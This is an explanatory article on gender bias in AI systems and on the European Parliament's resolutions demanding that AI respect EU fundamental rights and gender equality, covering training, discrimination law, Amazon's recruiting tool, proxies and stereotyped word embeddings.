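# Gender bias in AI systems and the European demand that AI respect fundamental rights and values

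## What do "gender bias in AI" and "fundamental rights and values" mean?

Gender bias in artificial intelligence (AI) is a systematic difference in how an AI system treats or portrays people because of their sex or gender. For example, a hiring tool has a gender bias if it scores women either lower or higher than equally qualified men. Researchers have looked for gender bias in search engines, translation software, credit scoring, face recognition and, more recently, the language models that employers use to screen job applications.

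In the European Union, gender bias in AI is also a legal and political issue. The European Parliament has argued in a series of resolutions that AI must respect the Union's fundamental rights and values, including equality between women and men. This argument uses terms from both computer science and European law, which do not correspond exactly. For example, much of what a computer scientist would call bias is probably lawful.

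### How a model is made

Most of the systems in this debate are machine-learning models, which learn their rules from examples instead of having programmers write them by hand. Programmers write a program that adjusts the model's parameters, a large set of numbers, until the model reproduces the patterns in those examples, called the training data.

A model that ranks job applicants might be trained on ten years of one company's applications. Each application has a label, the recorded outcome that the model has to predict, which here is "hired" or "not hired". The developers choose an objective, a formula for how wrong the predictions are. A common objective gives each example a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. For an applicant the company hired, the penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave "hired" a probability of 90%, and about 2.3 if it gave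 10%. Training changes the model's parameters a little at a time to reduce the average penalty.

That formula doesn't mention women or men, but if the company's recruiters preferred men, a model that also favors men will get a lower penalty, as long as something in the application reveals the applicant's sex. Deleting the "sex" field may not help much, because other features, such as a first name or a degree from a women's college, can serve as a proxy for it.

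A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns to predict and produce language from a large amount of text. The text supplies its own labels, since the task is to predict the next word (or, more precisely, the next fragment of a word). If the training data continue "the nurse said that" with "she" more often than with "he", the model lowers its penalty by also favouring "she". Developers then tune the model on human preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and the developers adjust the parameters to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. Developers can use this stage to discourage sexist answers, but it can also introduce the raters' own tastes or an overcorrection.

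Deployment, or putting a model to use, also involves choices. An employer decides what score earns an interview and whether a person checks the ranking. If one firm interviews the top 5% of applicants and another the top half, the same model can produce a wide gap between women's and men's interview rates at one firm and a narrow gap at the other.

In *Digitalisation and equal rights*, the European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE), an EU agency, distinguishes two faults in data. Data may not represent the population they are meant for, as when clinical research includes few women, or they may not measure what they are supposed to measure. The label "hired" arguably has the second fault, because it records what past recruiters decided, not who would have done the job well.

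### Three senses of "bias"

People who write about AI use the word "bias" loosely. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey by Blodgett and colleagues of research on language systems, found that the word often had different and sometimes inconsistent meanings, even in papers on the same task. Many papers did not explain what it would mean for a system to "discriminate". Most uses of "bias" have one of three meanings.

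**Unequal error** means that the system makes more mistakes about one sex than about the other. Lütz (2022), in *Gender equality and artificial intelligence in Europe*, mentions a gym whose software refused a woman entry to the women's lockers because it associated her title, "Dr.", with men. Male doctors did not have this problem. The corresponding ideal is performance that is equal across groups or differs for a good reason, which *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) calls "capability fairness".

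An **unequal outcome** occurs when the system selects women and men at different rates. This can happen even when the system makes no errors, as developers usually count them. For example, if 100 women and 100 men apply, the company's recruiters might have picked 10 of the women and 15 of the men. A model that reproduces all their decisions is 100% accurate for both sexes and still selects 50% more men than women. Whether that is unfair depends on why the recruiters chose as they did, which can't be determined from the model's accuracy.

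In **stereotyped portrayal**, the system depicts women and men by cliché. A well-known example comes from a 2016 study of word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words from similar contexts lie close together. The numerical difference between "man" and "woman" roughly matched the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". No applicant was being judged, and the system's output could not be checked against a correct answer.

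*Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) quotes an older definition, from Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996), in which biased computer systems "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. The definition at the start of this section leaves out "unfairly". It seems better to measure a difference first and argue about its fairness afterwards, particularly when the direction of the difference is disputed.

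### Two kinds of harm

Researchers also usually divide the harms of bias into two kinds, following work by Barocas, Crawford and others in 2017. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds a job, loan, service or opportunity from one group. Lütz's example is an algorithm that refuses a woman credit because it associates women as a group with lower creditworthiness. Representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes a group, demeans it or leaves it out. A standard example, which *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) cites, is an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women.

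*A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) divides representational harm further, following Crawford:

- stereotyping, which repeats common and often negative depictions of a gender;
- under-representation, a disproportionately low presence of a group;
- denigration, the use of historically or culturally derogatory terms;
- recognition failures, where an algorithm is inaccurate at recognising members of a group;
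- ex-nomination, which treats one group as the norm that needs no name, so that a text has "politicians" and "female politicians".

Whether a group is under-represented depends on what its share is compared with. Lütz searched for "CEO" on Google and DuckDuckGo, most recently in October 2021, and got almost no pictures of women. Lütz considers this out of line with reality and cites a figure of 7.7% for the share of women among chief executives in Europe. But a page of thirty pictures that matched that figure would show two or three women. A critic who finds that too few wants the results to show something other than the current proportion, which may be reasonable but is a different complaint from inaccuracy.

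*Characteristics of Harmful Text* describes representational harms as often "upstream" of allocative ones, but adds that they can also do damage in their own right. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* assumed in 2023 that language systems do not typically hand out opportunities. That assumption holds less well now, because the same language model can write a bedtime story and rank job applicants.

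### Sex and gender

"Sex" usually refers to bodily characteristics or to the entry in an official record, and "gender" to social roles, expectations and identity. Studies of AI seldom distinguish the two. Researchers typically take a person's sex or gender from a first name, pronoun, photograph or box on a form, and most studies record only two categories, women and men. Their results therefore have little bearing on people who are neither, or whose gender differs from their recorded sex.

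European law mostly uses the word "sex", but in a wide sense. *Directive 2006/54/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) is the main law on equal treatment of women and men at work. Its recitals note that the Court of Justice applies the principle of equal treatment to discrimination arising from gender reassignment, as well as to discrimination against someone for being "of one or other sex". The law is still built on a comparison between women and men. *Article 23* (2021), a legal commentary, criticises the Union for this, arguing that a concept of equality which relates women to men gives no basis for women's rights as such.

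### Values and rights in the Treaties and the Charter

The Union rests on two treaties. The Treaty on European Union (TEU) sets out its aims and institutions, and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) sets out most of its powers. The Charter of Fundamental Rights stands beside them with the same legal force. These are the articles that matter for gender equality:

- **Article 2 TEU** lists the Union's founding values, such as human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality and the rule of law. In the consolidated version on EUR-Lex (2008), the Union's law database, it goes on to describe a society marked by non-discrimination and "equality between women and men".
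- **Article 3(3) TEU**, in the consolidated version of 2020, requires the Union to combat discrimination and to promote equality between women and men.
- **Articles 8 and 10 TFEU** extend these aims to everything the Union does. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, it must aim to eliminate inequalities between men and women "in all its activities", and to combat discrimination based on sex and five other grounds when it makes policy.
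- **Article 19 TFEU** lets the Council, where national ministers sit, pass laws against discrimination. The Council must act unanimously, as the European e-Justice Portal notes, and Parliament must consent.
- **Article 157 TFEU** guarantees equal pay, which according to the European Commission has been in the Treaties since 1957. The 2016 text on EUR-Lex also has Parliament and the Council legislate on equal treatment at work by the ordinary procedure, which gives no single government a veto.
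- **Article 21 of the Charter** prohibits discrimination on any ground "such as sex".
- **Article 23 of the Charter**, as the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) prints it in *Article 23*, requires equality between women and men "in all areas". It permits measures that give specific advantages to the under-represented sex.

"Values" and "fundamental rights" are different things, although political texts tend to treat them as the same. Article 2 sets out the Union's values, and Articles 8 and 10 set aims for its institutions. A woman rejected by a hiring tool could claim a fundamental right in court, but she would be unlikely to succeed by relying on those provisions alone.

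Under Article 51, as published on FRA's site, the Charter applies to the Union's own institutions, and to the Member States "only when they are implementing Union law". The Commission's *When does the Charter apply?* explains that a Member State does this when it adopts a national law to carry out a directive or when its authorities apply a regulation. Article 51 does not mention companies that build or buy AI systems. The official explanations of the Charter, which guide its interpretation but are not law, state that Article 21 does not "lay down a sweeping ban" on discrimination in private dealings, as reproduced in FRA's *Article 21*.

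The Court of Justice has since gone further. In *CJEU Case C-414/16* (2018) (*Egenberger*), a job applicant sued a German Protestant organisation over a difference in treatment based on religion. The Court held that Article 21's ban on religious discrimination is enough by itself to give individuals a right they can rely on against one another "in a field covered by EU law". Rossi (2019), a judge of that court, traces this reasoning through several later judgments.

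*Egenberger* was about religion, but the Court said that Article 21 is no different in principle from the Treaty's own bans on discrimination, and it cited its 1976 judgment on equal pay for women. It would be surprising if sex received weaker protection than religion. The condition that Union law must cover the field of the dispute probably matters more. Union law clearly covers recruitment, so a rejected applicant has a good chance of invoking Article 21 against a private employer. Someone who objects to how a chatbot depicts women would first have to identify the Union law that governs the dispute.

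### Direct and indirect discrimination

The detailed rules are in directives. Directive 2006/54/EC (EUR-Lex consolidated text) bans direct and indirect discrimination in employment, expressly including in selection criteria and recruitment conditions. *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004) defines both kinds of discrimination the same way for goods and services, such as loans.

Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably on grounds of sex than another person in a comparable situation. A ranking model that subtracts five points from every applicant listed as "female" would do this. The comparison may be hypothetical, since the definition also covers how another person "would be" treated. This comparison is practical to test with AI because one can run the same application through the model again with a man's name, which is not possible with a human recruiter who remembers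 the first reading.

Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put one sex at a particular disadvantage. For example, an employer's model might subtract points for each year out of work. The rule applies to everyone, but it would weigh more heavily on women if more of them had interrupted their careers to look after children. The employer can defend the rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. This defence is not generally available for direct discrimination.

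Neither direct nor indirect discrimination requires intent, as Lütz points out, so an employer cannot defend itself by saying that no one meant the model to discriminate. Proxies are harder to classify. A deduction for attending a women's college is not explicitly based on sex, but a court might well see it as direct discrimination. Lütz found in 2022 that the Court of Justice had not yet interpreted any of these concepts in a case about an algorithm.

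Both definitions protect men as well as women. The law allows positive action, meaning measures that favour the under-represented sex to achieve full equality in practice. But Article 157 refers to measures that a Member State maintains or adopts, and a preference for women that emerged from training without anyone choosing it would be hard to fit within that wording.

A stereotyped search result does not fit either definition well. According to Lütz, a finding of discrimination requires a concrete act or behaviour, and pictures of male executives usually do not directly affect any identifiable person. They may later influence a recruiter, but a court would then examine the recruiter's decision. Representational harm therefore mostly lacks the fairly clear legal counterpart that allocative harm has.

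### The legal weight of a resolution

Article 288 TFEU defines the Union's main legal instruments. A regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every Member State, much like a national statute. The AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, is a regulation. A directive binds each Member State to a result but lets it choose the form and methods, so people usually encounter it as a national law.

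A parliamentary resolution is neither of these. EUR-Lex's *The European Union's secondary law* places resolutions among the acts that are "not intended to have legal effects". Parliament adopts an own-initiative resolution on a subject it chooses, to state a position or make a request. Under the European Parliament's Rules of Procedure (2025), a committee needs permission to draw up an own-initiative report from the Conference of Presidents, which is made up of Parliament's President and the leaders of its political groups. The full Parliament then votes on the text.

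Some of these resolutions formally ask the Commission to propose a law, because Parliament cannot propose laws itself, with a few exceptions such as the rules on its own composition. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Powers of the European Parliament* (2026) explains that such a request needs the support of a majority of all Members, not just those who vote. Even then the Commission "is not obliged to act", as Parliament complains in *Time for Parliament to have a direct right of legislative initiative*. In March 2026 Parliament approved, by 446 votes to 100 with 72 abstentions, a revised agreement with the Commission that is supposed to improve the follow-up to its requests, although the Commission can still refuse them.

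Parliament has much more power once a proposal exists. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, a regulation or directive needs the agreement of both Parliament and the Council. A text on AI that Parliament has "adopted" can therefore be either a binding law or a statement of opinion, and it is often unclear from news headlines which it is.

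## What has the European Parliament asked for?

The European Parliament made its main demands about gender bias in AI between October 2020 and November 2025, in resolutions on subjects including ethics, schools, consumer policy and women's rights. In each resolution, recitals beginning with "whereas" give Parliament's reasons, and the numbered paragraphs after them contain its requests. Both parts include claims about how AI works, mostly without evidence.

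### Ethics and the digital gender gap

On 20 October 2020, Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on the ethics of AI, robotics and related technologies, and attached a draft of the regulation it wanted. The European Parliament's *Digital future of Europe* (2021), a later resolution on AI and consumers, lists this request alongside two other AI resolutions from the same day, on civil liability and intellectual property. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about six months after Parliament's request.

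The European Parliament approved *Closing the digital gender gap* (2021) on 21 January 2021 by 598 votes to 45, with 40 abstentions. The Committee on Women's Rights and Gender Equality had drafted it. Most of it is about bringing more women into computing, through schools, mentoring, funding for start-ups and action against online harassment.

Two of its 37 paragraphs deal directly with bias in AI. In paragraph 21 Parliament recalled the importance of removing "conscious and unconscious" gender bias from algorithms, AI applications, video games and toys. In paragraph 33 it called for "further regulatory efforts" so that AI respects "the principles and values of gender equality and non-discrimination". It attributed these to Article 21 of the Charter, although Article 23 is the one on equality between women and men. The discrepancy matters little, but it is typical of how freely the resolutions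 mix values, principles and rights.

The same resolution contains an early version of the claim that male programmers lead to biased programs. Parliament cited a World Economic Forum figure that women made up 22% of AI professionals worldwide in 2018. It also gave this as a "gender gap of 72%", meaning that there were 72% fewer women than men (1 − 22/78). In recital M it called the shortage of women among software developers a concern, partly because of "potential" biases in AI applications. In paragraph 21 it added that biased products in turn lead fewer women to enter the field.

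Together, these claims describe a loop in which a mostly male workforce makes biased products and those products keep women out of the workforce. If the loop exists, the imbalance could persist even after everyone stopped discriminating deliberately, which would be a fairly good reason for governments to intervene. But Parliament gave no evidence for either half of the loop. Some of the supporting detail is also doubtful. Paragraph 21 describes the designers of software and services as mostly men "and the users mainly women", whereas recital I states that women worldwide use the internet less often than men.

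### Education, culture and the audiovisual sector

Parliament's fullest statement on gender bias in AI is in a resolution about schools, culture and broadcasting, adopted on 19 May 2021. Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's procedures, records 623 votes in favour, 12 against and 61 abstentions. The Committee on Culture and Education had approved the draft in March by 25 votes to none, with 4 abstentions, according to a press release that WiredGov reposted as *AI technologies must prevent discrimination and protect diversity* (2021).

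The European Parliament appears to have adopted its committee's draft, the *Report on artificial intelligence in education, culture and the audiovisual sector* (2021), without changes, since Parltrack lists a single vote on the whole text. The Spanish version of the adopted resolution, *La inteligencia artificial en los sectores educativo, cultural y audiovisual* (2021), matches the committee's English text in its passages on gender bias, apart from small differences of wording.

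Parliament described several ways in which AI could work against women:

- Data leave women out. According to recital G, innovations in technical fields have often relied "mainly on male data" and do not fully reflect women's needs. Recital H adds the lack of gender-disaggregated data, meaning figures recorded separately for women and men.
- Data record discrimination that already exists in society (paragraph 7).
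- Developers build in gender or social bias "inadvertently" (paragraph 14).
- The media and AI applications spread stereotypes through language and images (recital I).

The complaints about data need different remedies. A company that preferred to hire men might have as many applications from women as from men in its archive. The archive would not be "male data", but a model trained on it would still learn the recruiters' preference. Adding more applications from women would not help if the same recruiters labelled them.

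In paragraph 7, Parliament asked for the datasets used to train AI to be "as broad as possible" so that they represent society. It had just observed that biased datasets reflect discrimination in society. A broader dataset can fix the absence of women, but it may also record more faithfully how employers have treated them. Parliament also asked for someone to review the outputs for stereotypes and discrimination, and for AI to help find and correct human bias "where appropriate". These requests seem more promising because they don't depend on the data being free of discrimination.

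The best-known phrase in the resolution is in paragraph 4, where Parliament asked for AI that is "ethical by design" and has "no built-in bias". In the next paragraph it wanted AI to "respect and defend the values of the Union, notably gender equality". The more practical requests were:

- training for developers, so that they can find and remedy gender discrimination in their own systems (paragraph 10);
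- genderless images of robots and AI in education and culture, unless gender is a key factor (also paragraph 10);
- the collection of gender-disaggregated data and, if needed, the use of "de-biasing techniques" (paragraph 11);
- the treatment of education as a high-risk use of AI in the coming law (paragraph 12);
- diverse teams of developers and engineers (paragraph 14);
- explanations of automated decisions by public authorities, with human checks, a right of appeal and penalties for authorities that fail to comply (paragraph 17);
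- regular independent audits against "specified criteria", under the supervision of public authorities (paragraph 27).

Parliament did not specify criteria for the audits, and an audit's result can depend entirely on them. A model that exactly copies recruiters who favoured men would pass a test of equal accuracy but fail a test of equal selection rates. The phrase "no built-in bias" doesn't determine which test to use, because an auditor could claim that either one applies it. Parliament also softened the standard in paragraph 11, where it referred to correcting biases "which may have negative impacts", and in paragraph 15, where it insisted that efforts to eliminate bias "should not halt technological progress".

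### The women's rights committee's version

Much of this language came from the women's rights committee, which sent the culture committee an opinion (a set of suggested passages) prepared under the Portuguese Member Maria da Graça Carvalho. The culture committee printed the opinion with its report. The opinion contains, in nearly the same words, the recitals about "male data" and about incomplete datasets, and the demand for AI that is "ethical by design".

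The European Parliament's women's rights committee had warned against reproducing discrimination in AI systems "based on gender-biased algorithms" and in the social settings where people use such algorithms. In its resolution, Parliament kept a general warning against replicating discrimination but left out the phrase "gender-biased algorithms".

The opinion also made stronger claims than the resolution about who builds AI. One recital repeated the 22% figure and stated that the lack of women in AI development "increases the risk of bias". The women's rights committee expected more women in the field to reduce the risks from "so-called 'biased algorithms'" (paragraph 5), and it encouraged public authorities to buy from providers with gender-balanced workplaces (paragraph 6). The resolution that the 623 Members voted for contains none of these passages. It includes the milder request for diverse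 teams, and one of its recitals calls it "an absolute necessity" to close the gender gap in science, technology, engineering, arts and mathematics, so that the development of AI represents the whole of society fairly.

### Consumers and the digital age

On 20 May 2021, one day after its resolution on education and culture, Parliament adopted a resolution on AI and consumers, drafted by the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection. In paragraph 74, Parliament repeated that AI can discriminate because of biased datasets and recommended that development teams "reflect the diversity of society". It also said that AI must avoid "bias leading to prohibited discrimination", which is a different standard from the one in the previous day's resolution.

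This is much narrower than "no built-in bias". A translation program that turns every doctor into a man has a built-in bias, but probably not one that the law prohibits. One advantage of the narrower version is that courts already have definitions of prohibited discrimination, but it leaves out most representational harm, which the culture resolution had treated as a serious concern.

Parliament was also more confident here about how to address bias. In paragraph 60 it called ensuring the quality of training data "the most efficient way of reducing bias", a technical claim it made without comparing other methods. In paragraph 46 it argued that AI needs effective legislation and "not only guidelines".

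In the consumer resolution, Parliament was fairly optimistic about AI and equality. In paragraph 82 it welcomed the help that AI could give in fighting discrimination in recruitment and pay, provided that the risks are mitigated. In paragraph 85 it expected AI to contribute significantly to overcoming gender discrimination, provided that there is a suitable legal and ethical framework and that "conscious and unconscious biases are eliminated". The second condition is very demanding if taken literally. A more useful test might be whether an AI system discriminates less than the recruiters it replaces.

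In May 2022 Parliament adopted a further resolution, on AI in a digital age, which was the final report of a special committee. The Commission's proposal for the AI Act was already before Parliament, so Members could propose amendments to a binding law instead of relying on requests. The Union adopted the Act in 2024.

### The Gender Equality Strategy resolution of 2025

On 13 November 2025 Parliament returned to the subject in *Gender Equality Strategy 2025* (2025), which lists what it wanted from the Commission's equality strategy for 2026 to 2030. Parliament adopted it by 310 votes to 222, with 68 abstentions. Only a few of its 90 paragraphs concern AI. The women's rights committee prepared it, as it had the resolution of January 2021.

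In paragraph 44 Parliament said that the shortage of women in digital and AI work "inevitably results in biased algorithms". It therefore asked the Commission to promote gender equality in companies that work on AI, finance digital projects led by women, and promote a minimum number of women researchers in calls for AI research funding. It also wanted a target for women researchers' participation in AI projects.

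Parliament introduced the statement about biased algorithms with the word "reiterates", but its resolutions of January and May 2021 contain nothing so strong. In January it wrote of "potential" biases, and in May it asked for diverse teams to prevent accidental bias. Even the women's rights committee claimed only a higher risk in its 2021 opinion. Recital S of the 2025 resolution still relies on a figure from 2018, when women made up 22% of AI professionals.

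The word "inevitably" is also hard to reconcile with Parliament's other requests. Training for developers, broader data, de-biasing and audits are worth demanding only if a mostly male team can build an acceptable system by following the right procedures. If bias were inevitable until the workforce was balanced, these measures could at best limit it. Whether the sex of programmers affects their programs is an empirical question, discussed in the section "Do biased programmers make biased programs?"

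The other passages on AI in the 2025 resolution are mostly about online content and enforcement:

- In recital T Parliament asserted that gender biases "are enshrined in technology, including in AI systems", but also that technology developed ethically and "in a gender sensitive manner" can be an opportunity for women.
- In paragraph 52 it asked for measures to reduce the gender gap in AI, starting with girls' education from an early age.
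- In paragraph 54 it urged the Commission to fully enforce the duties to assess and reduce risks in the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the Union's law on online platforms.
- In paragraph 55 it was concerned that algorithms may "reproduce and amplify sexist or degrading content". It asked for more transparency and for "isolating AI-generated data by gender" to find patterns of discrimination, which presumably means comparing what a system produces for or about women and men.
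- In paragraph 72 it stated that the algorithms of social media platforms amplify extreme misogynistic content, and urged the Commission to punish very large platforms that fail to remove harmful content as the law requires.

Paragraph 54 reflects the change since 2021. Parliament had a law to point to and could ask for its enforcement. ("What does European law now require?" covers the law itself.)

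### What the votes measure

About 90% of the Members who voted or abstained on 19 May 2021 supported the resolution, compared with about 52% in November 2025. Members were voting on whole texts, so the difference doesn't show that support for tackling gender bias in AI had collapsed.

The 2025 resolution also took positions on several divisive issues. The European Parliament called for the Charter to include a right to abortion and for a financial mechanism to help women obtain abortions in other Member States. It condemned surrogacy, supported punishing the clients of prostitutes, and accused "far-right parties" of seeking to undermine established rights. Members could therefore have voted for or against the resolution regardless of their views on what it said about AI in paragraph 44. The Parliament's membership had also changed after the elections of June 2024.

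The large majority for the 2021 resolution doesn't show that Members specifically supported its passages on gender bias either. The resolution had 95 substantive paragraphs, on subjects including copyright, museums, subtitling and deepfakes, so few Members can have based their vote on the recital about male data. The vote does show that hardly anyone found the passages on gender bias objectionable enough to reject the whole text.

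### The argument as a set of premises

Parliament never laid out its case as a formal argument, but one can put it together from the resolutions:

1. Equality between women and men is a founding value of the Union, which must promote it in everything it does. (Normative. It is a fact that the Treaties contain this commitment, but that people ought to honour it is a value judgement.)
2. AI systems learn from data that leave women out or record past discrimination, and they reproduce these faults. (Factual.)
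3. Most of the people who develop AI are men. (Factual.)
4. A mostly male workforce makes biased systems more likely or, in the 2025 version, inevitable. (Factual.)
5. Biased systems harm women by denying them opportunities or spreading stereotypes about them. (Mostly factual, although it takes a value judgement to count a stereotype as a harm in itself.)
6. Existing laws and voluntary guidelines will not prevent enough of this harm. (Factual, as a prediction, although "enough" is a value judgement.)
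7. The Union ought to stop technology from undermining its founding values, as long as it does not halt technological progress. (Normative.)

Therefore, lawmakers must regulate AI, and developers must design it, so that it respects equality between women and men.

Parliament spent the least effort on premise 6. Its consumer resolution acknowledged that European law already applies to AI to some extent. An employer who rejected women on a computer's advice was breaking the law long before the AI Act. Someone who accepts all the other premises could still think the Union should properly enforce its existing directives before writing new rules. Parliament's best reply is probably that a rejected applicant can't easily find out how an algorithm scored her, which supports its requests for transparency and audits.

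The claims about data and the workforce support the conclusion independently. If programmers' sex made no difference to their programs, premise 4 would be false, but the argument from data would still justify testing and auditing AI systems. A minimum number of women researchers would then need another justification. Parliament offered several, such as women's access to well-paid work and the talent the European economy loses without them, but these apply to any profitable industry and have little to do with bias in AI.

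Parliament also assumed throughout that the bias runs against women. If some systems turned out to favour women, the core of the argument would still hold, because equality between women and men protects both, and a hiring tool that marked men down would violate premise 1 just as much. The diagnosis would need more revision, since it would be hard to blame "male data" or male developers for bias in women's favour, or to justify recruiting more women as the remedy.

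Parliament's demand that AI "respect" rights and values is indefinite because it covers requirements of very different strength. The weakest, in the consumer resolution, is that AI must not lead to prohibited discrimination. In the culture resolution, Parliament wanted AI to have no built-in bias and also to "defend" gender equality as a value. In recital B of the 2025 resolution, it added that gender equality requires equal "opportunities and outcomes", which could mean that a hiring tool should select women and men at the same rate even when their qualifications differ on average. A developer can test for discrimination and compare selection rates, but it is much less clear what a chatbot would have to do to defend gender equality, particularly when a user disagrees with Parliament about what equality requires.

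## How does gender bias get into an AI system?

In its resolutions, Parliament blames gender bias in AI on data that leave women out, data that record past discrimination, and a mostly male workforce. "Do biased programmers make biased programs?" examines the claim about the workforce. Faulty data do cause bias, but bias can also enter later, through the system's objective, the tuning of a language model on human preferences, or the way a company uses the output. Some of these can cause bias even if the data are perfect.

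### Missing data

Training tends to produce models that work better for the people who appear most often in the data. Suppose 90% of the patients in a medical dataset are men, and there are two possible models. One misdiagnoses 5% of men and 25% of women, and the other misdiagnoses 8% of both. Ordinary training will select the first because its average error is lower (7%), although it is wrong five times as often for women as for men. Each misdiagnosis counts equally towards the average, whether the patient is a man or a woman, and this dataset has too few women to affect the average much.

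Risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice may have a related fault. Their developers built and tested them mainly on men, according to *How AI Fails Women* (2026), a report by the Gender Equity Policy Institute, which campaigns on the issue. In validation studies of two such tools, women were less likely to be rearrested than men with the same score, so the scores overstated women's risk. One remedy would be to include each person's sex in the model's inputs, so that it could predict a lower risk for a woman than for a man with the same record. With a biased hiring tool, most people would instead remove sex from the inputs.

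### Biased labels and Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon built and abandoned the best-known biased hiring model. Dastin (2018) reported the story for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five anonymous sources who knew the project.

From 2014, a team at Amazon wrote programs to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team created 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The training data were résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men.

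By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system did not rate applicants for technical jobs neutrally. It marked applicants down for using the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and for having a degree from either of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills common among IT applicants, such as writing code, and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often. This is roughly what to expect from a model trained on past decisions. A skill that every applicant has cannot help predict whom the company will hire, so the model has to rely on incidental differences, many of which are related to sex.

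Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but this did not guarantee that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The company disbanded the team by early 2017. The models had also often recommended unqualified people, and their results were almost random. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin does not identify any woman who lost a job because of the tool.

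This was probably a case of biased labels, as people usually present it, but Dastin does not say what outcome the models were trained to predict. The outcome matters because a shortage of women among the applicants would not by itself teach a model to mark women down. Suppose that 800 men and 200 women applied and recruiters hired 10% of each. The word "women's" would not help a model distinguish the hired from the rejected. The model would learn to penalise the word only if recruiters had hired women at a lower rate than men.

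A model that instead scored applicants by their resemblance to the people already hired would favour men, because 80 of those 100 people were men. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman describes the tool this way, as a search for résumés that look like those in the training data. If that is right, Amazon's recruiters could have been perfectly fair, and the mistake was in what the developers designed the models to find.

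EIGE cites Dastin for the claim that "several US companies" used algorithms that put women at a disadvantage, but Dastin reported this only about Amazon.

### Proxies

Amazon could neutralise the word "women's", but not every word that women use more often than men. A simple example shows how much bias a single proxy can preserve.

Suppose 500 men and 500 women, all equally qualified, apply to a company, and its managers hire 50% of the men and 30% of the women. Developers delete the sex field and train a model on these decisions. The applications still contain a proxy for sex, such as a hobby that 90% of the women and 10% of the men mention. The managers ignored the hobby itself.

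| | Women | Men | Hired by the managers | Rate the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the hobby | 450 | 50 | 135 + 25 = 160 | 32% |
| Without the hobby | 50 | 450 | 15 + 225 = 240 | 48% |

The model can use only the hobby to make its prediction, so it predicts a 32% chance of being hired for everyone who mentions it and 48% for everyone else. The average prediction is 0.9 × 32% + 0.1 × 48% = 33.6% for women and 0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 48% = 46.4% for men. Deleting the sex field reduces the gap only from 20 points to 12.8. It also shifts some of the harm to men, because the 50 men who mention the hobby now get the same low score as the women who mention it.

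A stronger proxy preserves more of the gap. Here the proxy preserves 64% of it, which is the square of the difference between 90% and 10% (0.8² = 0.64). A weaker proxy, which 70% of women and 30% of men had, would preserve only 16% (0.4² = 0.16), or 3.2 points. But a real résumé contains many weak proxies, and a model that combines them may be able to infer sex quite accurately.

The way the company uses the predictions can matter even more. If it interviews the 500 applicants with the highest scores, it will interview everyone without the hobby, 450 men and 50 women. It would then interview men at nine times the rate of women, whereas the managers hired men at 1.7 times the rate of women.

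### Stereotypes in ordinary text

Language models can learn stereotypes from text, even without data on employers' decisions. Researchers first studied this closely in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older language software used to represent words. A program sets these numbers according to which words occur near each other in a large body of text, so if writers use "nurse" and "she" in similar contexts, the two words get similar numbers.

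In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined a word embedding that represented each word by 300 numbers and was trained on Google News articles. The embedding was gender-biased even though professional journalists wrote the articles. It produced the analogy in the title and also completed "father is to doctor as mother is to" with "nurse". The occupations most strongly associated with "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, while those for "he" were maestro, skipper and protégé.

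These associations come from the wider contexts in which each word appears, rather than from simple counts of word pairs. The phrase "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", because people tend not to mention what they take for granted. Counting such phrases alone would suggest that nurses are mostly men, but the embedding still placed "nurse" closer to "woman".

The embedding also contained proxies for gender. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67% of that association to gender. Software built on the embedding could therefore have matched a softball player to a receptionist's job without any mention of the player's sex.

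Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, found similar associations in an embedding made from web pages. They compared it with results from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words and ideas. The embedding reproduced a range of human associations, from harmless ones about flowers and insects to ones about race and gender. Some accurately reflected how women and men are distributed across careers.

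"No built-in bias" is a difficult standard for language software because some associations between gender and occupation are accurate. If most nurses are women, a program that associates nursing with women has learned a fact. The problem comes when someone uses that fact to judge an individual. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined a search for doctoral students in computer science that finds two web pages, identical except for the names John and Mary. The word embedding they studied placed computing terms closer to male names, so a search engine using it would rank John's page above Mary's, even though Mary fits the search equally well, however few women study computer science.

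Word embeddings of this kind are now mostly of historical interest, as are the early attempts to debias them (see "Can gender bias be removed?"). Current language models adjust their representation of a word to the sentence it is in, but they still learn by predicting ordinary text, so they can pick up the same associations.

### How a model exaggerates a skew

A model can also be more skewed than its training data. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to recognise what people in photographs were doing and who was doing it. In the training photographs, 33% of the people cooking were men. When the model labelled new photographs, it identified only 16% of the cooks as men. The gap between women and men roughly doubled, from about 33 percentage points to 68.

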